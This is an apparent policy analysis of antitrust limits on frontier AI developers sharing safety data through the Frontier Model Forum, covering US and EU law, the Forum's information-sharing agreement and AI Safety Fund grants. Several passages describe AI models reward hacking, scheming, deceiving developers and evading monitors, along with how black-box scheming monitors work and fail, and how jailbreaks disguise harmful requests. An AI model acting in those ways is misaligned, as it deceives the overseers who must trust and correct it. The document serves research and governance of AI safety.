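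Older guidelines on exchanging information were more practical. The agencies wrote them for healthcare, but companies in other industries relied on them too. The guidelines protected surveys of prices and wages if an outside party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed and none supplied more than a quarter of any statistic. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2023. The Forum's six members could still copy the survey design to publish, for example, an average rate of reward hacking. However, researchers could not learn from an average across five or six companies which models misbehave more or why.

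When the agencies withdrew the collaboration guidelines, they offered no replacement and only encouraged businesses to review the statutes and case law, as Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments* recounts. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and the FTC listed information and data sharing among the subjects that might need it. The comment period closed in May. The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). No replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November, when several of the Chamber's experts were still calling for guidance on AI safety.

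One relevant statement is still in effect. In 2014 the two agencies announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. It is less useful for discussions of model capabilities or release timing, which it was not meant to cover.

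### Which shelter fits which record

The table below applies the wording of the statutes to four kinds of record that a developer might share with the Forum's other members, because no court appears to have ruled on any of them. "Research Act" is short for the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

| Record | Best shelter | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak transcript | The 2015 exemption for cyber jailbreaks, and the Research Act for others | Whether a jailbreak that targets no computer system is a cybersecurity threat |
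| Test results on a released model | Research Act | Whether the members agree on what to do about a bad result |
| Reward-hacking logs from an unreleased model | Research Act | Whether the logs reveal capabilities or release plans |
| Safety-training data mixture | Research Act | Whether sharing it weakens competition to build safer models |

A jailbreak that makes a model help somebody break into a network closely resembles a cyber threat indicator. The term fits less well when the jailbreak makes the model explain how to grow a pathogen. The attacker has defeated a control, but the 2015 Act covers threats to information systems and the data on them, and no such system is in danger. Even without the exemption, the antitrust risk is low, because the record contains little that rivals could use to coordinate their products.

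Test results on a released model are probably the safest of the four. Any rival with an account could run many of the same tests, so sharing the results gives away little about future plans. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used publicly released ones. Felstead regards this as a limitation, because deeper collaboration would need access to unreleased models, but using released models also kept the legal risk down. The risk would rise if the companies agreed on a score that a model had to reach before anyone could sell it.

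Reward-hacking logs from an unreleased model are a harder case. They clearly count as research information, and nobody is attacking a computer system, so the Research Act is the only statutory protection that fits. But the logs might show that the model can complete tasks that no released model can, or that its training is nearly finished. Both facts are competitively sensitive, and Felstead notes that a competitor with access to non-public models could infer them.

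Stripping these details out would make the logs less useful, so the developer could instead wait until a few months after the model's release to share the logs. By then the capabilities and release date are public, so the developer could share nearly complete records at much lower antitrust risk. The delay matters more for an urgent warning than for a research dataset, so in urgent cases the developer could send a short description immediately and the logs later.

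The safety-training mixture also counts as research or production information, so the Research Act probably covers a simple exchange, but it may not cover what developers do with the mixture afterward. If customers care how well a model behaves, developers compete partly on their safety training, and sharing a mixture could make them stop trying to outdo each other. A plaintiff would compare this to the carmakers' case. The members could answer that each remains free to improve on the mixture, which would be much more convincing if they had never agreed to use it.

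The harder information is to share legally, the more commercially reluctant AI developers generally are to share it, so it is hard to tell whether they withhold it for legal or commercial reasons.

### The argument over an exemption

Felstead thinks most safety collaboration would probably survive a challenge, but that companies need clearer rules before they will risk the cost of an investigation. Meserole similarly told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that effective sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about what companies can share under antitrust and export control law. An antitrust exemption would not solve the problem of export controls, which can restrict technical information that reaches foreign nationals or foreign offices.

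The disagreement became public in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A few days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety, according to Bloomberg's account as relayed in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Kitson (2026) reports second-hand, in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, that Lehane said collective safety outweighs the need for an exemption, which is more about priorities than the law.

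Amodei and Lehane may disagree less than it seems. Amodei proposed that companies jointly slow development, which comes close to an agreement to restrict output, while Lehane was talking about safety discussions. A company could consistently think that it needs a waiver to slow down with its rivals but not to send them a transcript.

Officials have mostly been unsympathetic to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination would protect them from challengers. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. His view carries some weight because he was not known for leniency towards large technology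 companies.

Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, said in September that the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). The Department had reopened its business review programme more than two months earlier. If antitrust law were the main obstacle to pooling data, at least one company would probably have asked for a meeting. In early October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators. But they wanted a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and data sharing does not need one.

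Still, the companies have some reason to be nervous. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, declined to comment on joint work by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop others copying their models, but said his team monitors the area, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). On 18 September, paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint relies largely on public statements, including the other companies' favourable replies to Amodei's essay.

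That lawsuit is about the pace of development, not data sharing, and the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. But it shows how quickly a private plaintiff can use talk about safety as evidence of a conspiracy. Courts may find agency guidance persuasive, but it would not prevent such a suit. Only a statute can firmly protect companies against private plaintiffs, which is the best argument for some kind of exemption.

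The main argument against an antitrust waiver is that it would entrench the largest companies. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts in Congress. This is a serious objection to letting companies coordinate their releases or write standards that smaller rivals cannot meet. It is a weaker objection to an exchange of failure records, which gives the members no power over anyone else's products, but it becomes somewhat stronger if the records are valuable and outsiders cannot get them.

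Most experts who answered the Chamber of Commerce rejected an exemption but thought guidance would help. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller similarly argues that existing routes leave more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. They seem to be right about data sharing. One favourable business review letter for a specific data pool with rules on delay, access and permitted use would probably reassure company lawyers more than another year of debate about waivers.

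The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that Congress could pass, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity exemption. The May 2025 draft would protect any exchange of information or assistance "relating to a frontier model risk" if its purpose was to prevent, investigate or mitigate that risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports the bill. The bill would cover reward-hacking logs as long as the final definition of a frontier model risk included misaligned behaviour.

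*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) dates a narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to July 2026. Kitson describes it as a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, and says it was reportedly included in a defence bill. On that description, it would settle the doubt about biological jailbreaks but would not cover records of models that misbehave unprompted. It would therefore make misuse data even easier to share than alignment data.

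Felstead also suggests amending the Research Act to permit safety pauses, writing a safe harbour for AI safety research into new collaboration guidelines, and looking into Section 708 of the Defense Production Act. That section lets the President arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Section 708 might suit an emergency, but it would be a strange basis for a research dataset that academics could use.

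### European law

An American exemption would not protect developers from European law, and all six members do business in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition by object or effect. The by-object category is somewhat like the per se rule and can include exchanges of information about future prices. An agreement can still be lawful under Article 101(3) if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions and leaves substantial competition.

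The EU's 2023 block exemption for research and development, Regulation 2023/1066, spares qualifying companies from proving all this. Its recitals, which Felstead quotes, state that cooperation is most likely to promote progress when the parties contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. Transcripts from different companies' models are arguably complementary, because each company's transcripts may show failures that don't appear in the others'.

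But competitors qualify only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25% when they sign the agreement. The combined share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly exceed this in any market for frontier models. It is also unclear whether exchanging existing logs counts as joint research. A pool outside the block exemption is not automatically illegal, but its members would have to assess it under Article 101(3) themselves and be ready to defend their assessment.

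In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had met with Daimler and agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other technical work, including a standard filler neck for the tanks of exhaust-cleaning fluid and joint development of dosing software. A common format for AI incident records might be comparable to the filler neck, but an agreement that no developer's model should be much safer than the rest would be comparable to the cartel.

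## The Forum's own documents: what its members agreed to share

Despite their doubts about antitrust law, all six Forum members signed the information-sharing agreement the Forum announced on 28 March 2025. The Forum has since published several descriptions of the agreement, though apparently not its text. These descriptions are the main public evidence of what frontier developers are willing to share with rivals.

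### The March 2025 agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with members' experts and lawyers to settle what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. Sharing is voluntary, only members can take part, and the information must fall into one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functionality. The examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model fail), data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) and other attempts to get past safeguards.
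- **Threats** of unauthorised access to frontier models, or of manipulation of them. The examples are potential attackers, their methods and technical indicators of an attack.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, offensive cyberattacks and "model autonomy".

The Forum had already tried briefing members on each other's publications. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attackers, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms. This was a low-risk start, because the two companies had decided to publish the material anyway.

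Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, calls the arrangement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement". The phrase suggests that the agreement accompanies another contract, perhaps the Forum's membership terms, and that a company could belong to the Forum without signing it.

Without the agreement's text, outsiders don't know whether a member that never contributes can still read what the others send, which would allow free riding. They also don't know who decides whether a record fits a category, how long a recipient may keep it, or what happens to a company that misuses it.

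### What members may do with a shared record

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine purposes for which a recipient may use shared information. The table gives an example of each, assuming one member has sent another a set of jailbreaks.

| Permitted use | What the recipient could do with the jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Search its logs for the same attacks and attackers |
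| Safe development of models | Write thousands of similar attacks and train its model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if the attacks appear on its own service |
| Model evaluations | Run the attacks on its own model and count how many succeed |
| Safeguards | Adjust its filters to block them |
| Safety research | Study why the same attack works on different models |
| Safety guidance development | Revise its internal rules for releasing models |
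| Monitoring and detection systems | Raise an alert when an account tries variants of them |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check whether its other products have the same weakness |

The second use matters most for alignment datasets because it expressly includes generating synthetic data for fine-tuning, which means using a model to write new examples and then training a model further on them. If a member received 50 jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request as part of a novel, it could generate 10,000 requests with the same disguise and pair each with a refusal. It would also need a few thousand harmless requests about novels so that the model didn't learn to refuse those too.

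The same method would work for reward hacking. A member could use a few shared transcripts to generate thousands of coding tasks with tests that are easy to cheat, then train its model on honest attempts at them. Each company could therefore build a large alignment dataset from a small set of shared records. Outsiders would never see those datasets, and the companies might not see each other's.

Members may use shared records for model evaluations, including automated benchmarks and red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Using the same records for fine-tuning can make the results harder to interpret. Suppose 30 of 200 shared jailbreaks work on a member's model, and only 4 work after the member trains the model on variants of all 200. The model may have learned to resist the technique or only to recognise those particular attacks. To find out, the member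 would have to keep some of the shared records out of training. All six members would have to set aside the same records to compare results.

The broadest of the nine uses is safety research to promote responsible development and "enable independent capability and safety evaluations". "Independent" could refer to outside evaluators, or just to each company running its own tests. None of the nine uses expressly lets a recipient publish a shared record or give it to an academic partner. A member might be able to publish its conclusions, but other researchers could not check them against the data.

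The Forum limits every use of shared information to safety and security, which should make contributors less worried about helping a competitor. But the limit will be hard to enforce, since a contributor can't inspect a rival's training runs. Safety and commercial purposes also overlap. For example, a better filter blocks more attacks and refuses fewer innocent requests, which customers will pay for.

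### What members have shared so far

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from 16 February 2026, reports that members have shared information ranging from security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to improved safety protocols. A jailbreak repository is a collection of attacks, so members seem to have exchanged at least some data as well as warnings. The update also mentions sharing jailbreak-related "artifacts", which probably means prompts or files. The 2025 announcement does not use that word.

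The Forum also used the agreement to develop material on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, including guidance on model outputs and "related evaluation datasets". Dual-use prompts are requests that a legitimate user and an attacker might both make. A hospital technician and a terrorist could both ask how to keep a virus sample alive, and a company's security team and a hacker targeting the company could both ask how to find unpatched machines. A model that refuses all such requests is useless to defenders, so each developer has to decide which ones its model should answer. With a common set of prompts, developers could check whether their models answer and refuse the same requests.

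These datasets are the closest thing to pooled data in the Forum's published record. They apparently exist, but they concern misuse, and it is unclear whether several developers supplied the records. Members might have contributed real prompts from their own logs, or only commented on prompts that somebody else wrote.

In February the Forum said it aimed to share more about these resources later in the year. In its May brief, it mentioned only practical resources for addressing misuse risks. Its publications list of 10 September included neither the datasets nor the guidance. The Forum released its jailbreak rating framework in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) likens it to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. A common scale could help members decide which jailbreaks to report first. It could also become a substitute for sharing them,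 because a company can tell its rivals that it has found a severe jailbreak without sending the prompt.

The Forum may have a good reason to keep the dual-use datasets private. A list of prompts close to the point of refusal could show attackers what gets through, and the February update says some of the Forum's tools are too sensitive to publish because of such information hazards. But the Forum could describe the datasets without releasing them. An attacker would gain little from knowing how many prompts they contain, how members agreed on the right responses or how many companies contributed.

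The promised pilot with non-members is equally hard to trace. In February the Forum intended to start with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was "working to expand" the arrangement to them. In late June its *FMF Information Sharing* page mentioned no outside participant, and the September publications list had no announcement of one. Even if the pilot has begun since, its first participants would be competing frontier AI companies, so it would not help academics for some time.

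The Forum does not appear to have published figures for how much its members share. In May it called the first year's results promising and credited the agreement with concrete safety and security improvements at member firms, but it gave no examples. Its statements would be true whether six companies were exchanging hundreds of jailbreaks a week or two had each shared data once and the others had made small fixes.

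The Forum also depends on its members' fees, so it has an interest in giving a favourable account, though that account may still be accurate. Meserole's testimony that the channel exists carries some weight because lying to Congress is a crime, but he did not tell the subcommittee how much information passes through it.

Outside tests provide only an indirect check. If the leading developers were thoroughly sharing jailbreaks, their safeguards should become more alike. The large differences between models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggest that this has not happened yet, but that evidence is weak because safeguards might differ even more without the agreement. The Forum could tell outsiders much more, without publishing any jailbreaks, by reporting the number of records in each category, the number of members that contributed and the typical time from report to fix. An auditor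 under a confidentiality agreement could then check a random sample of the records.

### Sharing information about distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model by training on its outputs. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Adversarial distillation is training on the outputs of another company's model in violation of that company's terms of service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this.

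Two months later, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three American companies were sharing information through the Forum to spot large-scale copying of this kind, identify who was behind it and stop them. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, so one named company has acknowledged a specific kind of exchange. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, so the account of Google's and Anthropic's involvement depends on unnamed sources.

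The companies have a commercial motive. According to one anonymous source in the same report, US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. Most Chinese developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to run, so a successful copy can be much cheaper to use than the original.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also warns that a copied model can acquire the original's capabilities without its safety measures. For instance, a student model trained on code written by a frontier model may learn to program well but learn little or nothing of the frontier model's safety training. Meserole adds that when a developer openly releases such a model, attackers of all kinds can use it without any safeguards.

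The safety argument is sound but incomplete, because it does not explain where the companies draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable distillation. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate that people largely regard distillation by researchers as legitimate so long as the researchers aren't trying to build a commercial competitor. Yet a university group that distilled a frontier model and released the result without safeguards would create much the same danger as a company that did so. The developers have good reason to care about both the economic harm and the security threat. An article in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, treats the two as separate arguments for government action and considers the security threat more fundamental.

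Distillation is therefore about the easiest subject for members to cooperate on. A report about a distiller describes an outsider's behaviour, so it doesn't embarrass the company that sends it or reveal much about how that company trains its models. Each member also gains when the others act on the report, because a distiller that loses access to one model will probably turn to another. A transcript of a company's own model lying to a user has none of these advantages.

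Even here, the companies were reportedly limiting what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Their caution makes more sense for distillation than for alignment data. Rivals that agree to cut off a competitor's access could be accused of a boycott, but swapping reward-hacking transcripts doesn't exclude anyone from their products.

The published examples of what the 2025 agreement covers do not include distillation, although it arguably counts as unauthorised access to a model. If the members are using the agreement to cover distillation, they are willing to interpret its categories broadly when it suits them.

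Members' worries about distillation could also make them less willing to share alignment data. In its distillation brief, the Forum describes how attackers collect prompts, answers and chains of thought and use them as training data. A complete misalignment transcript can contain all three. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from users, but it may be the best place to look for deception. A company that sent a rival 5,000 full transcripts from its newest agent would also be giving that rival data it could use for distillation.

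The members could reduce this risk by keeping the transcripts on a secure server, where rivals could test their monitors without downloading anything. This would allow evaluation and some research but make fine-tuning on the transcripts much harder.

### Whether the agreement covers misaligned models

On a generous reading, the agreement could cover some alignment data. When a model cheats on a coding test, it is not working as its developer intended, so the transcript could count as evidence of a flaw in "intended functionality". However, the category is about exploitable flaws, and its listed examples all involve an attacker, ending with "other attempts to bypass model safeguards". Lawyers often interpret a general phrase by the examples next to it, and by that method a model that deceives its developer unprompted would probably fall outside the category.

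"Model autonomy" sounds more promising, but it fits capabilities better than it fits alignment data. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) discusses advanced autonomous behaviour as a threat, and its examples are AI systems that could recursively improve themselves or carry out AI research on their own. An alignment dataset mostly records what a model does without being asked. If a developer instructs a model to evade a monitor and it succeeds, the result is evidence of a capability and would fit the agreement fairly well. Evasion that nobody asked for is more alarming but would fit less well.

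The Forum's announcement, its February update and its May brief all name model autonomy as an example, but none explains what the term covers. Two days after publishing the brief, the Forum presented the agreement at a workshop of NIST, the US standards agency. The Forum's slides gave only CBRN and cyber as examples of capabilities of concern. Slides have to be short, so the omission of autonomy means little by itself. The February update reports that members have shared the kinds of information it lists, which include model autonomy. But the specific items it names are security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and safety protocols, so it is unclear what, if anything, members have shared about autonomy.

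The May brief has the best evidence on the other side. In it, the Frontier Model Forum names autonomous action and loss of control among the risks that information channels should address. It also argues that near misses and early warning signs often fall below the threshold for a formal incident report, and that voluntary sharing is a better way to reveal them. A developer that catches its model cheating in training and fixes the problem before release has a record of such a case.

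The permitted uses also suit alignment data better than the categories do. They include detecting anomalous behaviour and training models to close known safety gaps, and a company could use reward-hacking transcripts for both. A willing member could therefore probably justify sending such transcripts, but a cautious legal department could easily find grounds to refuse. No member is publicly known to have sent any.

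### Narrow scope and the most reluctant member

Critics could reasonably call this lowest-common-denominator disclosure. All six companies signed the agreement, so its scope had to be acceptable to the most cautious of them. Within that scope, each company seems to decide for itself what to send. The agreement thus appears to combine the two decision rules from the economic theory, unanimity for the scope and individual choice for how much each member shares. If one company had objected to naming deception as a category, the other five might well have dropped it to get a signature. But the Forum has not published drafts or minutes, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone proposed dropping it.

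The Frontier Model Forum says it kept the scope narrow deliberately. It argues that a small set of well-defined risks brings together the technical teams working on them, who then exchange information they can use. Under a vague mandate, it says, recipients get too many reports with no clear relevance to their decisions, and important information goes unshared because nobody has the job of receiving it. A narrow scope also keeps companies willing to take part.

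This is a good argument against an agreement to share everything, but it doesn't explain why misalignment is missing from the examples. "Transcripts of reward hacking by coding agents" is a narrower category than "vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws". A developer that monitors its agents presumably has people who would know how to use the transcripts. The Forum's reasoning supports a few precise categories, and alignment data could easily be one of them.

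Information hazards also don't explain why the members began by sharing biological and cyber information rather than alignment data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), which draws on discussions among experts, divides the results of biological safety tests into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those that developers should keep private. Some of these results could help somebody make a weapon, so caution is sensible. A transcript of a model faking its test results carries much less of this risk, so on hazard alone, alignment data should have been easier to share.

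Urgency is a better explanation, because biological and cyber misuse could cause mass harm soon, and members might sensibly have started there even if all six were eager to share more. Starting there would also fit the Forum's view that narrow sharing builds trust, in which case the scope should widen as members gain experience. The wording of the three categories did not change in substance between March 2025 and June 2026. But fifteen months is a short time for six rivals to widen an agreement, and their reported work on distillation suggests the range of subjects has grown in practice.

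Adding more companies could make the scope harder to widen, because if every signatory must approve a new category, any new signatory could block it. The Forum could avoid this with a separate protocol on alignment data that only willing members sign and only signatories can use. This would not be a radical change, since the 2025 agreement already seems to be an optional addition to membership. Two companies would be enough to start it.

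## The record of the joint funds: which datasets they paid for

Developers that are reluctant to exchange their own transcripts can still pay outsiders to collect new ones. Grantees can often publish what they collect, so a joint fund may also be the most direct way for the Forum's members to get data to academics. The AI Safety Fund has had about three years to produce data that both groups could use.

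### Who runs the AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the fund's start date as October 2023 and its size as more than $10 million, while the annual report gives $12 million. The first round awarded $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000. The second awarded just over $5.2 million to 11, an average of about $470,000. If the total was $12 million, no more than $2.8 million remained after the two rounds, enough for about six more grants at the second round's average. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security research.

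The fund approached its first grantees itself. For the second round it held open calls, which drew over 100 proposals by the end of January 2025. It made the awards in November, about ten months later. The Meridian Institute's closure may explain the delay, but that is a long wait for a project meant to test the latest models.

Until mid-2025, the fund was somewhat independent of the companies that paid for it. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the fund as independently administered by Meridian. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) for research on AI agents said that critical views of the funders would not disqualify applicants.

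The Forum now manages the fund directly, and its members' representatives sit on the board that oversees the Forum's executive director. If a grantee found that one member's model deceives users far more often than other members' models do, the grantee might have to seek further funding from an organisation that this member helps govern. Nothing in the Forum's announcements suggests that it has interfered with a grant, but applicants may choose less contentious topics without being asked.

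The change could also have an advantage, because the Forum's ties to developers make it better placed than Meridian was to ask for internal transcripts or early access to models. A transition notice, reproduced in an unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund website, presents the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as part of its value to the fund. But the announcement of the second cohort mentions neither transcripts nor early access, so there is no visible gain in access to make up for the fund's loss of some independence.

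It is unclear who chose the second cohort, because Meridian was in charge when the proposals came in but the Forum had taken over by the time the awards went out. The Forum describes the review as rigorous but does not name the reviewers. It could recover much of the lost independence by having an outside panel choose the grantees and by promising that no member can delay publication.

### The grants one by one

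The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives the recipient and title of each grant in the second cohort. The annual report does not list the first cohort, but it describes two benchmarks that grantees had completed by June 2025. Both presumably came from the first cohort, since the second cohort's awards were made five months later.

The table classifies the second-round projects by their titles, which are a rough guide. "Misuse" includes tests of whether a model has abilities that an attacker could exploit. "Not established" means it is unclear whether the project produced a dataset.

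| Recipient and project | Subject | Dataset and access |
|---|---|---|
| **First round** | | |
| SecureBio: Virology Capabilities Test | Misuse | Yes, gated |
| Nemesys Insights: Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark | Misuse | Yes, apparently unpublished |
| Ten other grants | Not established | Not established |
| **Second round** | | |
| Apollo Research: monitors for scheming agents | Misalignment | Not established |
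| Institute for Decentralized AI: oversight of multi-agent networks | Agent oversight | Not established |
| University of Toronto: sanctioning in multi-agent systems | Agent oversight | Not established |
| California Institute of Technology: detection of protein-based biothreats | Misuse | Not established |
| Faculty AI: automated red-teaming for biosecurity | Misuse | Not established |
| FAR.AI: the "safety-adversary gap" in language models | Misuse | Not established |
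| FutureHouse: benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design | Misuse | Not established |
| Morgan State University: cybersecurity work with and without AI | Misuse | Not established |
| Nemesys Insights: ICS benchmark and human uplift study | Misuse | Not established |
| SecureBio: agents and tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Misuse | Not established |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign: cyber risks of agents that use computers | Misuse | Not established |
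| **Total: 23 grants** | 10 misuse, 1 misalignment, 2 agent oversight, 10 not established | 2 datasets (1 gated, 1 apparently unpublished), 21 not established |

The fund has therefore paid for at least two datasets. Both concern misuse, and neither is available for public download. Several of the other projects would also be hard to complete without producing data. For example, the FutureHouse grant and the second Nemesys grant are both for benchmarks, according to their titles.

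Of the 13 grants with a known title, ten are about misuse and only Apollo's is clearly about misalignment. The other two, on oversight of groups of agents, might produce records of agents behaving badly, but they could equally be theoretical. The annual report lists identifying deceptive AI behaviour as one of the first round's three themes, so at least one of the ten unidentified grants probably concerned misalignment too.

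### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot a virus experiment. Textbooks contain many of the facts a virologist needs, but troubleshooting depends more on experience. A model that is good at troubleshooting could provide some of the expert help that a would-be attacker lacks.

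Experts validated the 322 questions, which come with photographs and microscope images. The images are original, so a model cannot have memorised them from the internet. A typical task might be to work out from a picture of a failed culture which step caused the problem.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biology can obtain the dataset. Restricting access limits the spread of material about risky laboratory methods and makes the questions less likely to end up in a model's training data, which would inflate the model's score.

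This is the fund's clearest success at reaching outsiders. University groups can use the same test as frontier developers, and the safety teams of open-weight developers seem eligible too. Open-weight developers particularly need the test because they cannot withdraw a model's parameters once people have downloaded them. Researchers without an institution might have more trouble getting access.

But the test doesn't help anyone to study misalignment, because a model could answer every question correctly and still be perfectly honest and obedient.

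### The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

Nemesys Insights, a research company, built the second benchmark to cover more of what an attacker would have to do. Its prompts range from planning an attack through acquiring and producing bacteria to delivery, and some do not involve biology. The developers kept prompts that were hard to answer with an ordinary web search, so a good answer suggests that the model gives an attacker help that such a search would not easily provide.

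*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes the finished dataset and a pilot test. The dataset has 1,010 prompts in three versions. One version names specific bacteria and places, one replaces the bacteria with a placeholder, and one replaces both. The answers are open-ended, so people have to mark them. For the pilot, 15 experts rated 942 answers from one model for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them.

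In June 2025 the Forum announced that the benchmark was complete but that its release depended on an information-hazard review. The review was still pending when the Forum wrote its annual report, after the November awards. The paper on the pilot has since been published, but it includes no download link or way to request access. The Forum's September 2026 publications list included no dataset. Nemesys could have released the benchmark privately or through another channel, but the public evidence best supports calling it unpublished.

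Ackerman and colleagues argue that the hazard is fairly low because the dataset contains no model answers. They are right that an answer key would be much worse, but a thousand expert questions in a sensible order could still show an attacker what to find out next, so reviewing them before release is reasonable. The version with placeholders for both bacteria and places is probably the least sensitive, and vetted researchers could receive it first.

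The pilot's 942 rated answers, each with a prompt, a response and expert labels, are closer to the alignment record in the opening section than the benchmark itself is. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the model's name because the model refused so few of the prompts that naming it could have helped attackers. Removing the dangerous answers would make the records safe to share but of little use for training a filter. This trade-off is much less severe for transcripts of reward hacking.

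### Apollo Research's monitors for scheming

Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deceptive AI, received its grant for "building black box scheming monitors for frontier AI agents". A model is scheming when it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. A black-box monitor checks the agent's inputs, outputs and actions for signs of scheming, without access to the model's internal calculations.

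A black-box monitor suits an outside group because it doesn't require access to the model's parameters. It would also be easier to share between companies than one built around a particular model's internals. If it worked on several developers' agents, all six members could use it without revealing how their models are built.

To build such a monitor, researchers need transcripts of agents that scheme and agents that don't. They can write scenarios that tempt a released model to deceive, or ask a model to invent examples of scheming. Either method can produce thousands of labelled transcripts, which would be an alignment dataset if Apollo published them. But invented scheming may be more obvious than real scheming, and a monitor trained on it might learn to recognise the style of the invented examples.

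The ordinary transcripts are just as important. Suppose one in 10,000 agent runs involves scheming, and a monitor catches 80% of those runs but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million runs, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A developer could not use such a monitor without an easy way to check the alarms. Researchers need a large sample of normal agent activity to estimate the false-alarm rate properly, and the developers hold most of that data.

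Of the projects the fund supports, Apollo's therefore seems best suited to using the members' own records. A member could remove customers' details from 100,000 routine agent transcripts and contribute them without having to admit that its model had schemed. Or it could run Apollo's monitor on its own servers and report only the number of alarms and the results of manual checks. The announcement describes neither arrangement.

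It may also be too early to judge what the grant produced. The call for agent research limited each project to one year and $500,000, so a project that began after the awards in November 2025 could run until late 2026.

### Why the members' money came without their data

The AI Safety Fund limited its first round of grants to projects that studied deployed versions of general-purpose models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's April 2024 announcement, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The announcement doesn't explain the limit, but there are good reasons for it. Other researchers can repeat experiments on released models, companies don't have to trust grantees with unreleased ones, and the antitrust risk is lower.

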